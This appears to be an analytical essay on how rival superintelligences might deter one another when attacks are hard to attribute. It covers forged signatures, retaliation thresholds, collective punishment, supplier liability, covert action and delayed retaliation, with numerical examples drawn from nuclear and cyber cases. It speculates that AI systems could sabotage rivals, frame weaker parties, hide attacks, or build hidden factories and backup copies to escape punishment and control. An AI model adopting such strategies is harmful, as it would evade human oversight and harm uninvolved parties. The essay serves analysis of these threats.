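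An innocent B might be able to show that forgery is possible by publicly signing a message in A's name. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that an attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. But B could only give such a demonstration if it knew how to forge signatures itself. A rival that had found a weakness would have good reason to keep it secret. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too.

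Older records can remain useful if rivals already hold their fingerprints. A forger who learns in 2027 how to produce signatures that would have been valid in 2025 could write a false log and date it 2025, but its fingerprint would not match the one A's rivals received that year. This protection depends on nobody being able to make two different logs with the same fingerprint, which is a different mathematical problem from factoring. The parties could also sign every record with two unrelated methods, so that a forger would have to break both, but a superintelligence able to break one might be more likely than most forgers to break the other.

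Signatures don't have to rely on factoring. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites the result that secure signatures exist as long as there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI is learning to break codes at a good time because much of the world is replacing its algorithms anyway. He makes exceptions for the case where AI solves all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on and for a possible world that they call Minicrypt.

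In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist but there is no public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets without first sharing a key. Signed logs and chip records could still work there, but oblivious transfer could not, so A and B would lose the protocol that let them check their joint limit without revealing their figures. If one-way functions didn't exist either, no digital signature would be secure, and rivals would have to rely on physical seals, inspectors and copies of records kept where an attacker couldn't reach them.

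## Can threats work when the culprit is uncertain or cannot be proved?

When rivals can forge signatures and disguise their attacks, a victim often has to decide whether to retaliate against a rival that only probably attacked it. Even a victim that is certain who attacked may be unable to convince others, or may suffer more from accusing the attacker openly than from staying silent.

### The retaliation threshold

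Let y be what the victim gains by hitting the guilty party, and z what it loses by hitting an innocent one. If it gives its suspect a probability P of being guilty, retaliation gains P × y and loses (1 − P) × z on average, so it pays only when

P > z / (y + z).

The victim has to be more than 90% sure if z is nine times y, and more than 99.9% sure if z is 999 times y. If three suspects are equally likely at the start, evidence against one of them needs a likelihood ratio above 18 to pass the 90% threshold and above 1,998 to pass the 99.9% threshold.

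The main reason for a very large z is that an innocent party may strike back. A guilty party may do so too, but it expected a response and may prefer to leave matters there. An innocent one sees an unprovoked attack and has reason to expect more. Suppose that A would gain 20 by punishing its attacker if nobody struck back, that a guilty rival would start a war over the punishment 10% of the time, and that an innocent one would do so 90% of the time:

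| Cost of the war to A | y | z | Confidence A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 45 | 75% |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 190 | 1 | 171 | 99.4% |
| 200 | 0 | 180 | No confidence is enough |

A would lose far more than 200 in a war that could destroy it, so it would not retaliate unless it had already committed itself to doing so. Other parties can make a war more likely by misreading events. Hayes warns in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* that states responding to the same attack may each misinterpret the others' moves and escalate quickly.

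A high threshold lowers p, the attacker's chance of retaliation. If 70% of attacks leave A more than 90% sure who did it, but only 10% leave it more than 99.9% sure, raising the threshold from 90% to 99.9% cuts p from 0.7 to 0.1. An attacker that would lose 50 from retaliation then expects to lose 5 instead of 35, so an attack that gains it 10 becomes worthwhile.

The threshold also varies between suspects. A might need to be 60% sure of a weak rival's guilt before retaliating, but 99% sure if the rival could destroy it. The strong rival can then attack safely as long as A remains less than 99% sure it is guilty. If it wants someone else to be punished for the attack, the weak rival is the obvious one to frame.

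### Punishing every suspect

A victim that cannot tell its suspects apart might threaten to punish them all, but after the attack it would have little reason to do so. As Baliga and colleagues point out, if the victim must be more than 50% sure of a suspect's guilt before it wants to retaliate, it can't be that sure about each of two suspects when only one of them attacked.

Some collective punishments are easier to carry out. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how a cartel can discourage cheating without ever identifying a cheat. Its firms agree to restrict their output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price was caused by overproduction or weak demand. The firms therefore agree that whenever the price falls below a set trigger, all of them will return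 to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the restrictions.

A firm that overproduces earns more at first but makes a price war more likely. If price wars cost firms enough, no firm cheats. Price wars still happen, because demand sometimes falls by itself. In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling low enough to trigger a price war, which lasts ten weeks. The cartel then has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in them, although every firm has kept to the agreement. The firms know that nobody cheated, but if they ignored low prices, cheating would start to pay. These numbers roughly match Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railways in the 1880s.

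Rival superintelligences could likewise suspend trade or shared computing after any unexplained failure. If an attack raised the chance of a suspension by 60 percentage points, and each party lost 50 in a suspension, attacking would add 30 to the attacker's expected loss. That would deter an attack worth 10 even if nobody identified the attacker. The threat is believable because no party gains by continuing to cooperate once the others have stopped. A threat to launch missiles at every suspect is less believable, because the victim would lose z for each innocent party it hit.

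Suspensions still hurt the innocent, who would lose 50 every time a machine broke down for no clear reason. They also reward framing. If B loses 50 from a suspension and C, which is more self-sufficient, loses only 5, C may stage a failure to hold B back. A rival outside the agreement would lose nothing from the suspension.

Blagden's proposal to threaten something that all the suspects value has similar weaknesses. In his example, Russia could threaten interests that all NATO members share without knowing which member had attacked it. He accepts that such retaliation could hurt innocent states and civilians, and that a third party might stage an attack to get its enemies punished.

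### Holding suppliers liable

A victim that can't identify its attacker may still be able to trace the weapon to its source. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) proposes a "negligence doctrine" for nuclear terrorism, under which the United States would retaliate against the state whose material the terrorists had used. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* argues that such a state always exists, because terrorists could receive a bomb from a state, steal a bomb or its ingredients, or build one from illicitly obtained material, and each route depends on a state's deliberate act or negligence.

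Liability gives owners a reason to be careful. Suppose an owner faces a penalty of 50 if a theft leads to an attack, and spending 3 on better guards reduces the chance of this from 10% to 2%. The guards save the owner 4 in expected penalties, which is more than they cost.

Once a theft has happened, however, the same penalty gives the owner a reason to hide it. Suppose that an attack will follow 50% of the time if the owner says nothing, but only 10% of the time if it reports the theft and others help to look for the material. An owner that reports loses 4 through sanctions and embarrassment and will certainly face the penalty of 50 if an attack follows, so its expected loss is 4 + 10% × 50 = 9. If it says nothing, investigators have a 30% chance of tracing the material after an attack, so its expected loss is 50% × 30% × 50 = 7.5. It therefore keeps quiet, which makes an attack five times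 as likely. Waiving liability for owners that report thefts promptly would cut the expected loss from reporting to 4, but it would also reduce what a careless owner loses from a theft. Liability also gives states a reason to put false samples into the reference libraries that investigators rely on.

The threshold is also a problem for retaliation against a powerful supplier. In 2011 a Moldovan lawyer tried to sell highly enriched uranium on the black market, and forensic analysis indicated that it very probably came from Russia. Global Security Review notes that the United States would find it hard to hold a nuclear equal responsible for lax security. It adds that Russia has its own reason to guard the material, because terrorists are most likely to use a stolen bomb near where they stole it.

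Holding one party liable for another's attacks has worked better when the liable party was weak and could control the attackers. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) describes a case from 2008, when Islamic Jihad fired rockets at Israel from Gaza. Israel announced that it would hold Hamas, which governed Gaza, accountable for every attack from there. According to the paper, Hamas usually tried to restrain Islamic Jihad between then and 2017.

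Owners of superintelligences could be liable in the same way for whatever their systems did, even if the systems acted on their own. Chip makers, cloud companies and DNA suppliers could be liable for attacks that relied on their products. If the penalty were a fine or the loss of access to new chips, punishing the wrong party would do it much less harm than a mistaken military strike. But an attacker could still choose whose tools to steal, and would have a strong incentive to choose the rival it most wanted to see punished.

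### Letting the innocent clear themselves

A could exempt from punishment any suspect that opens its records and shows they are clean. Suppose A thinks B is 50% likely to be guilty. An innocent B could produce clean records only 80% of the time, because logs are sometimes missing or ambiguous, and a guilty B could fake them 10% of the time. Clean records then lower the probability of B's guilt to 11%, and a failure to produce them raises it to 82%. Each suspect that clears itself makes the others look more suspicious, which puts pressure on them to open their records too.

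The scheme depends on how hard it is to fake clean records. If a guilty B could fake them 80% of the time, A would learn nothing from the records. Signed chip records or publicly verifiable certificates would help, but the parties would have to start keeping them before the attack.

An innocent party may also have other things to hide, such as a secret project or an unrelated spying operation. If guilty suspects always refuse to open their records and innocent ones refuse 60% of the time, a refusal raises a 50% probability of guilt to only 62.5%. A could also stage an attack on itself as a pretext for reading its rivals' records. An inspector whom all sides trusted could reduce both problems by reading the records in private and reporting only whether they were consistent with an attack. Under Blagden's alternative, a suspect gives up whatever it gained from the attack and doesn't have to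 reveal any records.

### Defences that need no culprit

Blagden thinks denial should usually come before punishment, partly because it spares civilians and partly because rivals may not believe that a government would carry out a threat to harm civilians. Resilience, the ability to recover quickly, also makes an attack less worthwhile. Suppose an attack would set A back ten weeks, which is worth 10 to the attacker, and attribution is so poor that attacking adds only 5 to the attacker's expected loss. If backups and spare hardware let A recover in four weeks, the attack is worth only 4, which is less than the added loss. The backups also protect A against accidents.

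Resilience helps less against an attack that could destroy A outright or change its goals without A noticing. Backups also take hardware that A could have used to stay ahead, and A can't prepare for methods of attack it hasn't thought of.

Strong defences can also worry a rival, because a superintelligence that can survive retaliation is harder to deter from attacking. If A moves its hardware underground, B may not be able to tell whether A is preparing to survive an attack or to launch one. Defences that protect against sabotage but not against open retaliation would be less alarming, though few defences are likely to protect against only one of them.

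### When the victim knows but says nothing

Edwards and colleagues use a model they call the blame game to explain why a victim may keep quiet about an attack. In the model, an attacker is vulnerable to blame if the victim can strike back or if exposure would damage the attacker politically. Blaming a vulnerable attacker hurts it and benefits the victim, but blaming an invulnerable one achieves nothing and makes the victim look weak. Saying nothing also hurts the victim, for example through public anger at the government's inaction.

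A victim that knows it is dealing with a vulnerable attacker always blames it. If it knows that the attacker is invulnerable, it does so only when silence would cost more than a futile accusation. If it is unsure, it makes the accusation when the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

(cost of a futile accusation − cost of silence) / (gain from an effective accusation + cost of a futile accusation).

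Suppose the victim gains 5 from a successful accusation, loses 10 from a futile one and loses 1 by staying silent. To accuse, it has to be at least 60% sure that it can hurt the attacker. If public anger raises the loss from silence to 4, 40% is enough. If the victim lost nothing by staying silent, the formula would be the same as for the retaliation threshold, which instead concerns how sure the victim is that it has the right attacker.

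In 2007 Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria probably knew Israel was responsible but had no good way to punish it, and made no accusation. Japan also made no direct accusation when China tried to get a detained fishing captain released by stopping exports of rare earths that Japanese electronics companies needed. The United States was slow to blame Russia for leaking Democratic Party documents in 2016. It made the accusation as public pressure grew, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work. Edwards and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that the model is plausible but don't test it.

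In this model, an invulnerable attacker always attacks, however good the victim's forensics are, but a vulnerable attacker holds back if it thinks the victim is likely enough to know whom to blame. Edwards and colleagues' conclusion that better attribution rarely helps the victim therefore seems too strong for vulnerable attackers. They recommend making attacks less rewarding or blame more painful instead. But they themselves find that a large gap in attribution ability is dangerous, because the side that can't identify attackers expects to become a victim and may decide to strike first.

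The model treats blame and punishment as one act, but a victim can also retaliate without saying anything in public. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019), a review of a book on covert conflict, mentions reports that the Obama administration decided to answer Russia's interference with covert cyber operations. Quiet retaliation doesn't require evidence that would convince allies, and a guilty party can probably guess why it is being punished. An innocent party wouldn't know why, and might treat the retaliation as a new attack by an unknown enemy. Quiet retaliation also does little to deter other rivals unless they find out about it.

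### Secrets that everybody knows

Governments sometimes deny running covert operations even though nobody believes them. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, call this implausible deniability. They argue that historians have paid too much attention to whether a covert operation stayed hidden and too little to whether its sponsor acknowledged it. In 1964 British officials already distinguished "untraceable" operations, which nobody could prove were British, from "deniable" ones, which might well look British but which ministers thought they could get away with denying in Parliament. Egypt's President Nasser knew enough about one deniable operation in Yemen to send the people running it a Christmas card.

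An open secret can keep a conflict from growing. By early 1952, American intelligence agencies knew that Soviet pilots were fighting American ones over Korea. The CIA reported that up to 30,000 Russians were involved, with more than 150 aircraft in combat every day. The Soviet government hid this, and the American government helped hide it for decades. According to Winter-Levy, Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* explains that both governments wanted to keep the war limited. If Americans had learned that Russians were shooting down their pilots, they might have demanded a wider war. Hiding the intervention also showed Washington that Moscow cared enough to fight but wanted to avoid an open confrontation. Carson developed the argument earlier in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015). Cormac and Aldrich give a more recent example from February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed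 forces in Syria and a refusal to acknowledge what had happened helped defuse the crisis.

It is hard to show that these governments stayed quiet to avoid escalation. Syria's silence in 2007 could equally have come from weakness, as in the blame game. *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action* (Duffield, 2024) offers another explanation, that governments use covert action to support the stories about security threats that they tell the audiences they depend on for power.

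Open secrets also help attackers. *Crisis of Secrecy* (de Buchet, 2025) argues that better attribution has strengthened NATO's collective response to Russia, and that Russia has adapted by carrying out operations that others can identify but that it never acknowledges. Cormac and Aldrich write that such ambiguity leaves room for allies to disagree about how to respond. They warn that it may bring a short-term advantage but increase tension and the risk of conflict in the long run, because rumours spread and the sponsor loses control of them. The intended message can also fail to reach the people it is meant for. British special forces carried out raids against Indonesia in the 1960s partly as a warning, but communication within the Indonesian army was so poor that the raids failed to deter it.

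### Would superintelligences need the fiction?

A superintelligence serving a government would have to deal with that government's voters, generals and allies, so the Korean reasoning could apply to it almost unchanged. One acting for itself would have no angry public to calm, and it might have better ways to show restraint than pretending to hide an attack, such as letting a rival inspect the limits it had set on its own forces.

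Other superintelligences could still act as an audience. Suppose B attacks A, and A would lose 5 units by retaliating. If only A and B know about the attack, A would lose 1 unit by letting it pass. If C and D also know, they may conclude that A is an easy target, and A would lose 8 units in later attacks if it let this one pass. A would therefore retaliate only if C and D knew, so both A and B would have a reason to keep the attack secret. They could do so only if C and D didn't discover it themselves, and capable rivals with good sensors might well discover it.

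Binding promises could make it useful to pretend that the attacker was unknown, even if everybody knew the truth. Suppose A had programmed itself to retaliate for every proven attack and later found that a war with B would be ruinous. A's best way out might be to prevent anyone from proving B's guilt, and B would gladly help. Rivals that foresaw this would expect A's promise to fail in the most dangerous cases, so A would do better to bind itself to an investigation by somebody else.

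### Retaliation that comes late

A victim with a very high evidence threshold may have to wait months before it can retaliate. The delay gives innocent suspects time to clear themselves, which lowers q. A late response can still deter, as long as the victim keeps the means to retaliate and the attacker doesn't become invulnerable in the meantime.

Suppose investigators eventually identify the attacker in 60% of cases and never accuse anyone else. The attacker gains 10 from the attack and would lose 50 from retaliation, so the threat deters only if the chance of retaliation exceeds 20%. If the opportunity to retaliate has a 5% chance of disappearing each month, the threat still deters when identification takes 21 months, but not when it takes 22. If the monthly chance is 20%, investigators have only four months. These limits are shorter for an impatient attacker. If it cares 2% less about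 a loss for each month of delay, the 21-month limit falls to 15.

A 5% monthly risk may be pessimistic for states, since few countries become invulnerable in a year or two. Superintelligences could become invulnerable much faster, and an attack could speed this up. Sabotage that gave B a three-month lead might let it build hidden factories or backup copies that would protect it from punishment. A would then need to identify B within those three months, even if its evidence remained usable for years.

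Rivals could also agree in advance on punishments that an attacker can't escape by growing stronger. Each could deposit hardware or money with a third party, which would confiscate the deposit if proof of an attack emerged later. If an attacker had a 60% chance of eventually being identified, its deposit would have to be worth at least about 17 to it to deter an attack worth 10. The third party would need to remain strong enough to keep the deposit from its owner. No deposit would be large enough to deter an attack that promised control over everyone, including the third party.
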